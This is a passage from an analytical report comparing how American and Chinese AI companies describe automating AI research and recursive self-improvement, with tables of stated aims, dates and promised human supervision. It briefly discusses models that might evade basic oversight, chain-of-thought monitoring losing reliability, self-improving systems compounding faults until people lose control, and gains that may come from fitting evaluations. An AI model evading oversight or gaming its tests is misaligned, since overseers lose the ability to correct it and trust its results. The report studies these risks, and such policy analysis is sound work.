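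Both documents also express strong reservations. OpenAI admitted that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". It argued that the benefits of automated research did not necessarily justify pursuing rapid RSI, and that the decision must depend on human control and informed democratic choice. It promised to slow or stop development if it could not make its systems safe enough. Pachocki wrote that he did not think greatly accelerating deep learning research, especially in the short term, was the right thing for researchers to do collectively, but that the current path leads there. He thought the hard part was getting there in a way that keeps people involved, and he listed finding ways for them to stay in the "self-improvement loop" as part of OpenAI's first priority.

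OpenAI has therefore stated a direction but left open whether it will go as far as "full RSI", its nearest equivalent to an intelligence recursion. A company in this position can do nearly all the work that a recursion requires before deciding whether to start one.

OpenAI published a follow-up report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), on 18 November 2026. This time it defined RSI as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". By that definition, every lab whose engineers use AI to write code is already engaged in RSI. OpenAI wants the law to require labs to track and publish indicators of RSI, which would give rival governments some of the transparency that Field and colleagues' interviewees favoured. But it added that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI".

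In that sentence, OpenAI told readers what not to infer from its reports, but it did not say that it has no such intention. Pachocki's statement about the focus of research was only ten weeks old, and OpenAI did not withdraw it. The two statements are consistent if the company is heading towards RSI in the broad sense and has not decided about full RSI.

The November report also gives some evidence of what people would contribute to a supervised system. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's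 coding agent. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still credited people alone. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer. If they lose it, their role would be reduced to approving what the system suggests.

### What Anthropic expects and what it wants

Anthropic's fullest statement is *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. They reserve the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This definition is very close to an intelligence recursion and much stricter than the one OpenAI adopted in November. So when Anthropic says it has not reached RSI and OpenAI reports on its progress in RSI, they mean different things.

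Anthropic has no dated goal. Favaro and Clark include a timeline of how people at the company have worked, from staff writing code on their laptops, through chatbots and coding agents, to the agents of 2026, which can hand hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "Closing the loop", which is dated "20XX?", agents can build and train models themselves. The closest thing to a schedule is an extrapolation that in 2027, if the current trend holds, AI systems could handle tasks that take a person weeks.

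They describe three ways AI development could go. Progress could stall because training reaches a limit or because chips or electricity run short, but they think this unlikely, since none of the abilities they can measure has levelled off yet. They think it more likely that AI will do much of the work of developing AI while people continue to set directions and judge results. If the trends continue, they also consider it plausible that AI systems will eventually build their own successors, while people mostly oversee and check a growing "virtual lab" that AI systems run.

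Pachocki describes the 2028 researcher as a whole research lab with people in charge, which resembles that virtual lab. The main difference is that he would have people set the goals, while Favaro and Clark do not say who would. So Anthropic might count a project as full RSI even if OpenAI could truthfully say it worked under human supervision.

Clark has been bolder about timing. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quoted his argument that AI systems could "in the near future" design, build and train more capable successors on their own. Each version of Claude, Anthropic's model, might then build the next. He was describing what could become possible, not a plan. In his newsletter, Clark wrote that he believed we were in the early stages of the singularity, which he defined as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make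 sense of them.

Others at both companies share the expectation. In July 2026, several of their senior staff, including Anthropic's chief executive, signed a joint statement that Clark reprinted. It starts from the premise that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and asks the US government to support work on ways to pace that development.

Anthropic says it wants more time. Favaro and Clark think slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, and they want the world to have the option of a pause. They present self-improving AI as something that would result if a trend continued for long enough, and they do not say that Anthropic wants it.

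But Anthropic is partly responsible for the trend. The company delegates a growing share of AI development to Claude because this speeds up its work, and it tests each new model on how much it can speed up a piece of AI training code. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* remarked that the company raised the idea of a pause "while also teaching its AI to build itself". Favaro and Clark partly acknowledge this when they write that the outcome depends on whether the trend continues and on what people choose to do about it.

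A rival government that judged the companies by their declared goals would find more to object to at OpenAI, which has named a target and a date. If it judged them by what they were doing, Anthropic's lack of a declared target would make little difference.

### Automated researchers as safety researchers

Both companies connect automated research with making AI safe. OpenAI made this connection before it set its current goals, at least as early as 5 July 2023, when it announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that nobody knew how to control it. Developers align models by having people judge their behaviour, but people would not be able to judge the behaviour of systems much smarter than themselves.

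The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it work out how to align more capable systems. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, described the plan in the same terms on the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI gave the team four years, until mid-2027, and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured up to then.

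OpenAI's plan depended on being able to trust the first automated researcher. OpenAI planned to train it using other AI systems to help people evaluate work too difficult for them to judge alone. The company would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. Finally, it would test its own methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught them.

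OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before the four years were up. Sutskever and Leike had already left, and Leike went to Anthropic. OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher but changed its role. In 2023 the automated researcher's job was alignment. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was pursuing automated research "in part" because this could help to solve alignment, and that an automated AI researcher "can also be" an alignment researcher. Under this plan, the same system would improve AI models and make them safe.

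Pachocki gives several reasons for thinking this could work. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learn in training to new situations, and he doubts anyone will find one soon without more powerful AI. Past progress on alignment has also come from general progress in AI. Training on human feedback, for instance, was both an advance in alignment and the key to the first AI assistants. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AIs, for example by securing computer systems against agents that can break into them.

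Anthropic has said less in favour of the idea, but it has published an experiment. In April 2026 it gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for AI that is more capable than they are. OpenAI's 2023 plan included a version of the same problem, which was how to extend human oversight to tasks that people cannot supervise.

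Anthropic measured success by how much of the gap was closed between how well the weak supervisor did on its own and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic cautioned that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products.

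Kahn thought Pachocki's case was circular because Pachocki proposed more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. He also saw a tension between this proposal and Pachocki's hope that labs would slow down voluntarily. But building automated researchers would still be worthwhile if they improved safety faster than they created new dangers, so the disagreement is about whether they would.

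AI agents might make models more capable well before they could make them more trustworthy. Pachocki observes that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to measure. The agents in Anthropic's experiment worked to raise a score that people had devised. Researchers have no comparable score for whether a model will keep its values in a situation unlike any in its training, or when it believes that nobody is watching. OpenAI wrote that it could not assume that safety would keep pace, and Favaro and Clark are least certain about this part of the future they describe. They think self-improving models might find solutions that people have missed, but also that small faults might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

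The safety argument does little to distinguish the companies' projects from the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter. Agents working on alignment need the same kinds of chips as agents working on the next model, and a lab can switch chips from one task to the other. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, other models took up about 85 per cent of the computing power freed in the training workloads the company examined. A foreign intelligence service would have trouble telling from outside which kind of research a lab was doing, and OpenAI's automated researcher is meant to do both.

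## What Google DeepMind and other American companies say they are building

Google DeepMind does not seem to have announced a goal of automating AI research, with or without a date. But the man who led it until August 2026 says every leading lab is focused on self-improvement. Its engineers have used AI to shorten the training of Google's own models, and its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that could replace Google's research teams. Elon Musk has predicted that xAI will fully automate model development by 2027, and investors have put about $1.85 billion into two other American start-ups whose purpose is to automate research.

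### Hassabis on self-improvement

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. At Davos in January 2026, he said that Google was looking into models that keep learning "out in the wild" after training. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* treated this as recursive self-improvement, but it is quite different from automating AI research. A model that keeps learning changes itself as it works, perhaps by picking up a customer's habits, whereas in an intelligence recursion AIs design a new and better model.

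DeepMind has built self-improving systems before. Its AlphaZero programs taught themselves chess and Go in 2017. Axios noted that a computer can easily check whether a planned chess move is legal, but Hassabis said, "The real world is way messier, way more complicated than the game." AI research falls between games and the real world. A machine can check whether code runs or a test score rises, but it is much harder to check whether a line of research is worth pursuing or a new model is safe.

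In May 2026 he ended Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that his team had debated the line beforehand, and that by "singularity" he meant the present era. In an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he admitted using some terms that were "a little bit provocative" to get governments and economists to prepare. He expected AGI around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible.

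He said of RSI, "All the leading labs are quite focused on that." He expected clear gains in research speed, as well as risks. So far he saw only "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive.

This is the closest Hassabis came to stating a goal. He was presumably including his own lab, but he did not say how much of the research he wanted AI to take over. Axios described RSI as systems that materially speed up their own development, and AI-assisted research could do that with people still in charge.

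Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab in August 2026 to become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chair of DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over, wrote of doubling down on "our Gemini models, frontier AI research, and the products we build", according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. This is an ordinary description of a commercial lab, with no equivalent of OpenAI's goal for 2028.

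### How AlphaEvolve improves Google's training

Google had already used AI to improve its own AI. AlphaEvolve, which it announced in May 2025, combines large language models with evolutionary search, as Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* explains. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores candidate solutions. Versions of Google's Gemini read some of the best attempts so far and suggest changes to the code. AlphaEvolve scores each new version and keeps the promising ones as starting points for the next round. Most suggestions can be useless, because the evaluator easily filters them out.

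AlphaEvolve has improved on a method of matrix multiplication that had stood for about fifty years, and it has written code for scheduling work in data centres. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training a model. When Google announced AlphaEvolve, it said the system had found a better way to divide up one large matrix calculation in Gemini's training, which made the calculation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by one per cent.

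Gemini models had therefore helped to train Gemini, which is RSI in the broad sense, but the gain was small. If each generation cut the next one's training time by one per cent and nothing else changed, it would take about seventy generations to halve the training time.

People also had to choose the problem and write the evaluator for AlphaEvolve. Anthropic's researchers likewise gave Claude agents a safety problem and a scoring rubric. AlphaEvolve automates the search for a solution once somebody has defined success, so it is a tool for AI-assisted research. Recursive self-improvement would also require AI systems to decide which problems to solve and how to recognise a good answer.

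### Google's thresholds for automated research

Google's most precise statements about automated research are in a document about risk, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026. The framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions. Two of these levels concern machine-learning research.

- **Acceleration.** Google's use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.
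- **Automation.** A model can fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost as the team.

The acceleration level, unlike the definition of intelligence recursion, covers a large speed-up in which people still do part of the work. Google would count that as crossing the level, since the level depends on the pace of progress, regardless of who does the research.

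The automation level is closer to recursive self-improvement, but it describes what a model could do, so Google could reach it and still keep every researcher at work. Because of the cost condition, a model that could replace a team at ten times the team's cost would not qualify until its price came down.

Google worries about the automation level for reasons similar to Hendrycks and Khoja's. It warns that anyone with a model at that level and enough computing power could quickly reach far more powerful capabilities, which could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence. It therefore recommends exceptional security against theft, provided the whole industry adopts it.

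Google recommends less security for the acceleration level because it expects the speed-up to come from many models built into how a company works. A thief who stole one model would get only part of the benefit. If Google is right, stealing a model would do less to close the gap between China and the United States than a reader of Wildeford and Delaney might suppose. In that case, a rival that could not catch up by theft would have more reason to consider sabotage.

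Neither level requires Google to stop. Google could keep developing a model that had crossed one of them if it judged the model's security adequate. Before releasing the model or using it internally for high-risk purposes, the company would need to make a documented argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. Google sets a lower level for models that might be able to evade basic oversight. For those, it promises regular risk assessments and, if necessary, extra safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, which Pachocki says is becoming less reliable.

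Google has not reported reaching either research level. It said in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of its critical levels. The forecasting site FutureSearch found that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon marked both research levels "CCL not reached". The card, which summarises how Google built and tested the model, is dated 13 October 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index. FutureSearch judged that Google was still well short of the "alert thresholds" that Google sets to give early warning of a crossing. It put the chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027 at roughly 31 per cent.

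These results depend on Google's own judgement. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed much of the April revision but criticised its limited external accountability. Google can use private information about its research to decide whether it has crossed a level, which is sensible because nobody else can see how fast its teams are working. It plans to tell government authorities that it has crossed a level if it finds an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. If Google thought its precautions were sufficient, a foreign government might find out only from a model card.

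### xAI, Microsoft and Meta

Musk has gone further than Altman or Hassabis in predicting research without people. In March 2026, at an event that TeamDay's *Elon Musk* identifies as the Abundance Summit, he said each of xAI's Grok models builds the next and that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop". He said the process was not yet fully automated but might be by the end of 2026, and would be no later than 2027. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, called this a target, though his words can also be read as a prediction.

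Whether it is a target or a prediction, it matches an intelligence recursion much better than OpenAI's goal does, because OpenAI promises some supervision. But it is weak evidence of how close xAI is. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI only about a month earlier, and Fortune (2026) reported that Musk was rebuilding xAI from the ground up after many staff had gradually left. Musk wrote that xAI had not got its foundations right the first time.

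Microsoft has described a more limited goal. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in 2025 that the company was working towards "humanist superintelligence", which would serve people and stay within limits. The Los Angeles Times quoted him as ruling out "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

Suleyman's promise is about the finished system. A company could let AIs do all its research and still sell a carefully limited product, so his essay does not settle whether Microsoft would run a recursion. A rival government worried about loss of control would probably care more about the research than the product.

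In the summer of 2025, Meta set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, who had written *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and Schmidt months earlier. In a public letter that July, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, though slowly. He promised "personal superintelligence", meaning an assistant that would help people pursue their own goals, and contrasted it with plans to automate all valuable work.

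Zuckerberg was mostly describing a product, and he set no date for automating research. If declaring superintelligence as a goal makes a project a bid, Meta was making one. Wang presumably doesn't consider Meta's project a bid, since he went on to run the lab after warning that states would sabotage such bids. His reason may be that the paper leaves room for commercial competition.

### Start-ups founded to automate research

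Recursive Superintelligence is named after both recursive self-improvement and superintelligence. Its chief executive is Richard Socher, who also headed the search company You.com. In January 2026 he told Axios that "AI is code, and AI can code", and that AI could automate the scientific method if somebody could "close that loop in a correct way". The Next Web (2026), reporting on the company in May, described self-improvement as AI that automates parts of its own research and so becomes better at finding further improvements.

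GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* reports that the company raised $650 million in early funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, co-led the investment and so has an interest in making the plan sound promising. GV says the company is building an "open-ended architecture" that teaches AI to improve its own code. "Open-ended" here refers to algorithms that keep making discoveries without a fixed end point, whereas AlphaEvolve works towards a score chosen in advance.

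Discovery Loop has a similar aim and closer ties to Google. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to found it with his colleagues Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described the aim as speeding up machine-learning research and scientific discovery, and eventually automating them. According to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026), Discovery Loop wants to automate the whole "experimental loop", in which a researcher proposes a hypothesis, runs the experiment, evaluates the result and learns from it. It will start with machine learning, using its systems to speed up its own work before offering them to others.

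Discovery Loop's plan is recursive, at least in the broad sense. By December 2026 the company had 43 people and $1.2 billion, and it said it had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents work on its models and infrastructure. Infobae noted that Dean gave no data for his claim that his staff were at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knew. Small (2026), in *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company*, wrote that Discovery Loop wants AI to run experiments from idea to result "without a human in the loop". This was a journalist's description, whereas Dean has spoken of helping researchers and engineers solve harder problems.

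Alphabet also invested in Discovery Loop, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*, and Small wrote that Google would supply its cloud computing for the first year. Google has set no public target for automated research, but its parent company has helped fund two start-ups whose purpose is automated research. A foreign government that looked only at Google's statements about its own lab would miss these investments.

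Both start-ups are small by the standards of frontier labs. They are making a bid for superintelligence more plainly than Google is if a declared aim is enough, but Google's lab is a far more serious candidate if a bid requires research on a scale that could advance the most capable models.

### The American companies compared

In the table, "supervision" means what a company has promised about people's role once AI does much of the research. Most of the companies have people closely involved now.

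| Company | Stated aim | Date set | Human supervision promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Yes, but it has not specified which decisions people will keep |
| Anthropic | No target; it expects AI that builds its own successors to become possible | None | No specific promise; it expects people to oversee and check the work |
| Google DeepMind | No target; it is exploring models that learn after training | None | Internal review before release or high-risk internal use of a model past a threshold |
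| xAI | Fully automated development of new models | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | None; Musk expects people to drop out of the process |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | None | Limits on the finished system's autonomy, not on how Microsoft develops it |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" | None | None specified for research |
| Recursive Superintelligence | AI that improves its own code, as a route to superintelligence | None | None specified |
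| Discovery Loop | Automating the experimental loop, starting with machine learning | None | None specified |

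## What Chinese companies say they are building

Three Chinese companies have described AI systems that improve themselves. MiniMax reported in March 2026 that its M2.7 model had helped develop itself, and the company expects such work to eventually continue without people. Alibaba's chief executive has described a path to superintelligence that ends with AI upgrading its own design. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, raised about $5 billion in September 2026, partly to build what it calls a "fully self-training" system. None of the three has set a date comparable to OpenAI's March 2028 target.

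### MiniMax and M2.7

MiniMax released M2.7 on 18 March 2026. In its announcement, MiniMax called M2.7 the company's first model to take a deep part in its own evolution. Most of the work MiniMax described is part of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

MiniMax first had an internal version of M2.7 build its researchers an agent harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a memory. The company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (Chen, Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), states that people wrote none of the code.

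The reinforcement learning team then used the harness in its daily work. A researcher discusses an idea for an experiment with the agent, which reviews the literature, prepares the data and launches the experiment, following a preset specification. While the experiment runs, the agent reads the logs, analyses the measurements, fixes bugs and adjusts settings. MiniMax wrote that this might once have taken several researchers from different teams, and that they now step in only for critical decisions and discussions.

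MiniMax said M2.7 did 30 to 50 per cent of this workflow. CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) described the figure as applying to certain research and development scenarios, so it doesn't cover all of MiniMax's research. MiniMax did not explain how it arrived at the range. If the range refers to working time, Amdahl's law implies that the team would work at most 1.4 to 2 times as fast, even if M2.7 did its share instantly.

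People also kept making the decisions, an arrangement Chen and colleagues sum up as "humans steer while models build". Researchers plan the experiments and review the results before any major change of course, and the agent may do limited analysis on its own between reviews. This is AI-assisted research, much like what OpenAI was doing in September 2026.

M2.7 did work alone on a narrower job. MiniMax asked it to raise a model's programming performance by changing the harness around that model. In each of more than 100 rounds, M2.7 studied failed attempts, planned a change, edited the code, ran the evaluation, compared the results, and kept or reversed the change. It searched for better sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into a model's output. It also wrote more specific guidelines for the work and added a check that detects when an agent repeats itself. MiniMax reported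 a 30 per cent improvement on its internal evaluations.

None of the changes MiniMax lists altered the model's weights. M2.7 improved the setup in which a model works, and people chose the objective and the score, as they do for Google's AlphaEvolve. M2.7 also chose changes by their results on the evaluations, so part of the gain may come from fitting those particular tests. MiniMax did not say whether it repeated the measurement on new tasks.

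After reporting this result, the company says it believes self-evolution "will gradually transition towards full autonomy", with AI coordinating data, model training, evaluation and other stages "without human involvement". The list doesn't mention choosing what to research, though "other stages" could include it. Otherwise, the process it describes is very close to an intelligence recursion.

The sentence reads as a forecast, and Anthropic has made similar forecasts without calling them goals. But MiniMax then said it had run some preliminary tests "to this end", which suggests it is working towards the future it predicts.

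In those tests, M2.7 entered 22 machine-learning competitions from MLE Bench Lite, a set published by OpenAI. After each attempt the agent wrote a short memory file and criticised its own results, then used both to plan the next attempt. MiniMax ran three trials of 24 hours each. In the best, M2.7 won 15 medals, nine of them gold. Across the trials it won medals in an average of 66.6 per cent of the competitions, compared with 51.5 per cent for the previous model, M2.5.

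In its announcement, MiniMax ranked the result behind only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The technical report shows Claude Sonnet 4.6 ahead of it too, at 72.7 per cent. Each competition is small enough to run on one graphics processor, and someone else has already set the question and the way to score the answer. MiniMax gave a later model, M3, a task closer to research, which was to reproduce an award-winning paper on how language models learn during fine-tuning, though the question still came from that paper.

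### Alibaba's road to superintelligence

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in a speech at the company's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025 that AGI now appeared inevitable and would be only a beginning. He said it would be followed by artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass human cognition and be able to improve itself (English transcript in Geopolitechs, *Alibaba CEO*, 2025).

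Wu divided the route into three stages. In the first, AI learns from people by training on their written knowledge. In the second, where he placed the industry in 2025, AI acts in the world, using tools and writing code to pursue goals that people define. In the third, which he called "self-iteration", AI surpasses people.

Wu gave two requirements for the third stage. First, AI would need raw data from the physical world instead of the human summaries it now mostly relies on. His example was a car company that plans next year's model from customer surveys. He thought an AI with access to all the underlying data about the vehicle could design a far better car. Second, AI would have to learn by itself, which for Wu included building its own training infrastructure, improving how it handles data and upgrading model architectures.

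An AI that upgrades model architectures is doing AI research. Much of the rest of Wu's third stage resembles the models Hassabis described at Davos, which keep learning after their training ends. Wu did not distinguish this continued learning from AI research, and he did not say whether people would approve the upgrades. He mentioned human-defined goals in the second stage but not in the third.

afraw (2025), in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, a commentary on the speech, called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence, and a break with the industry's cautious way of talking about AI. Wu did not drop the subject. In November he presented three similar stages at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where, as Zhang (2025) reported, he named the last two AGI and ASI.

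Wu was also selling cloud computing, and said the world might have only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms. He connected Alibaba's spending of 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years with the arrival of superintelligence, and expected the company's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. But he described no project in which Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, was doing AI research or would start by a given date.

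If declaring superintelligence as a goal makes a project a bid for it, Alibaba has made a bid as plainly as Meta has. But Alibaba's speech is much weaker evidence of a programme to automate research than MiniMax's announcement, which describes work that a team was already doing.

### Z.ai's self-training system

Z.ai develops the GLM models and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. On 13 September it announced it was raising $5 billion from new shares and convertible bonds. Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales* (2026) reported that about 60 per cent of the proceeds would go to next-generation models and a "fully self-training system", but did not explain what the system was.

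*智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, a Chinese-language article from the technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), sets out the definition of recursive self-improvement that Z.ai gave in the filing. The next GLM models will train in environments that the previous generation has built. Z.ai calls this a closed loop, which has three parts.

- **Data.** Models generate training examples, partly by playing against one another. Other models, fixed rules and test runs filter the examples, and people check a sample.
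- **Environments.** Agents collect real-world tasks and turn them into practice tasks for training. They attempt each one, write a program that verifies the answer and check that a solution exists.
- **Infrastructure.** Models help to write and tune the low-level software that runs the company's training and serves its products.

Despite the word "fully," people still check some of the data under this definition. Models only "assist" with infrastructure, where Z.ai expects them to take part gradually. The definition does not include GLM choosing research questions or deciding when to train or release its successor. The loop is nevertheless recursive, because one generation prepares much of what the next learns from. M2.7's changes to a harness did not shape the next model as much.

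If a model writes both the practice task and the program that marks the answer, a flaw in its judgement can affect both, and its successor may learn the flaw. Favaro and Clark at Anthropic worry that small faults could compound in this way over generations of models.

Global Times' *Z.AI raises $5 billion via share sale, bond issuance* reported that 60 per cent of the money, about $3 billion, has to cover recursive self-improvement, the next GLM models, and the computing power used to train models and serve customers. 量子位 overstated the plan when it wrote that the whole 60 per cent was aimed at recursive self-improvement. Z.ai did not give a figure for self-training alone. It expects to have spent all the proceeds by 30 June 2028, three months after the date OpenAI set for its automated researcher, but this deadline does not commit Z.ai to any result.

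The filing is still firmer evidence than Wu's speech, because a listed company can face legal consequences for misleading investors about how it will use their money, while a chief executive can be wrong about the third stage of AI without facing any. Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie also repeated the aim in late August, when, according to 量子位, he told a results briefing that the next model, GLM-6.0, would aim at self-evolution. He was answering critics who thought the company was good only at post-training, the later stages of training a model.

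Tang returned to the subject in November, when he called RSI a critical pathway to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). OpenAI's Pachocki holds much the same views.

### Other companies and the universities

There is little evidence that DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot or Xiaomi has any such aim. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, which first appeared in the South China Morning Post, reported that DeepSeek developed a harness in August 2026 that lets models work through long tasks, run code and use other software. Such a harness is useful for AI research and many other jobs, so it is weak evidence of what DeepSeek intends.

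On 17 September 2026, researchers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published "The Last AI Built by Humans" with colleagues from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. The paper describes five stages of recursive self-improvement. An AI first carries out improvement procedures that engineers have designed, then chooses how to upgrade itself, then works out what new information or experience it needs, then adapts after release, and finally keeps refining the methods by which AI improves.

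The paper counts an improvement as recursive self-improvement (RSI) only if it lasts beyond a single task and passes to successor systems. By that standard, M2.7's 100 rounds of harness editing qualify only if later models keep using the improved harness. Z.ai's plan fits better because it is meant to pass improvements on to later systems. The paper predicts faster progress in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery but gives no timetable. It calls for verified testing environments to establish that each update is safe and beneficial before anyone deploys it.

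The paper doesn't support the claim that ByteDance plans to stop employing human researchers, though its title could easily be cited as evidence for it. Company researchers often publish with academics on subjects that their employer has no programme to pursue, and a road map for a field is not a company's plan. Similarly, a university demonstration such as ASI-Evolve, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, may show that a technique works at a small scale, but not that any company with thousands of chips has decided to use it.

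CNA's report does not mention Moonshot or Xiaomi. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised $3.5 billion in the summer of 2026, but Global Times reported nothing about automated research in connection with the money. Either company may still have addressed the subject, since Z.ai's definition appeared in the small print of a share sale, where few people outside the financial press would look. These four companies have not attracted notice for an announcement like OpenAI's, and a general ambition to build AGI, which is common in the industry, would not count as one.

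### The effect of chip limits

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and American companies have more computing power. In an article carried by CNA, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told reporters that Chinese researchers were very good at "squeezing performance from scarce hardware", but the limits "do still bite".

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* contains examples of such squeezing. The M2 models have about 230 billion parameters but use fewer than 10 billion of them at each step, which makes them cheap to run. In reinforcement learning, many of an agent's practice runs share the same opening, and MiniMax's software computes the shared part only once, which makes training up to 40 times faster. Chen and colleagues present these methods as their own proposals and, like the OpenAI researchers who credited people with the central ideas behind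 Astra, give no sign that a model thought of them.

A lab short of chips would gain less from recursive self-improvement, so chip limits affect which parts of research are worth automating. MiniMax described its autonomous tests as exploratory work in "low-resource scenarios". A contest that runs on one processor needs little compute, so a company can repeat it for 24 hours at a time.

Software that gets more out of chips is a more attractive target. Z.ai plans to invest in adapting its software to different chips, and it wants models to help with the same low-level code. Alibaba has a similar need. According to Geopolitechs, it had been training smaller models on its own chips since early 2025, as a partial substitute for Nvidia's. Moving training to unfamiliar chips takes a lot of specialised programming, which AI agents can do well because programs are easy to test.

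Chip limits could therefore push Chinese companies towards AI that improves its own infrastructure before AI that proposes new ideas. They may also make automation more appealing as a way to save resources. "The Last AI Built by Humans" argues that self-improvement could reduce the computing power needed to build a model as well as the labour.

The shortage may have eased somewhat for companies with money. Z.ai told investors that conditions for obtaining good computing power were fairly favourable and that it would both buy and rent. It also said that capacity takes time to come into service after a contract is signed. Z.ai was asking for $5 billion, so it had a reason to sound confident.

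### Reading both countries by the same standard

The Chinese companies' statements are weaker than OpenAI's on timing but no vaguer in content. MiniMax has gone further than OpenAI on the role of people.

| Company | What AI is to take over | Date set | People's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Data, training, evaluation and other stages of development | None; "gradually" | People steer now; none in the end |
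| Z.ai | Making training data and practice tasks; helping with infrastructure | None for a result | People check samples of data; the rest is unspecified |
| Alibaba | Upgrading models and the systems that train them | None | Unspecified for the final stage |

English-language reporting leaves some of this out. Reuters gave the name of Z.ai's system but not Z.ai's definition of it, which explicitly mentions recursive self-improvement. MiniMax writes of "self-evolution", Wu of "self-iteration" and Z.ai of "full self-training", so anyone searching for a Chinese "automated AI researcher" could miss all three. Poor coverage can't fully explain why these claims are missed, though, since MiniMax published its own in English.

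A fair comparison would give the same kind of evidence the same weight whether it comes from China or the United States. The Decoder compared MiniMax's account with one from OpenAI, whose Codex team had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to find bugs during the model's training, manage its deployment and evaluate test results. The two companies described much the same practice, so if M2.7's work on itself is a sign of a bid for superintelligence, so is Codex's. Wu's third stage, like Musk's predictions and Zuckerberg's letter, is a chief executive's account of where the technology is going, and it should count for less than a budget or a description of daily work.

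MiniMax's sentence about development without human involvement is a harder case. If OpenAI, which promises supervision, had posted it, it would have made headlines as a plan to remove people from AI research. An American official who treats the sentence as a plan but dismisses Musk's prediction of fully automated development by 2027 as talk applies a double standard, as does a Chinese official who does the reverse.

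The same standard should apply to Chinese and American companies' statements, but the companies don't warrant equal concern. A company with more chips can act on its statements sooner. As long as American companies keep their advantage in computing power, Beijing has more reason to worry about OpenAI's date than Washington has to worry about MiniMax's forecast.

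## How much AI research is automated now

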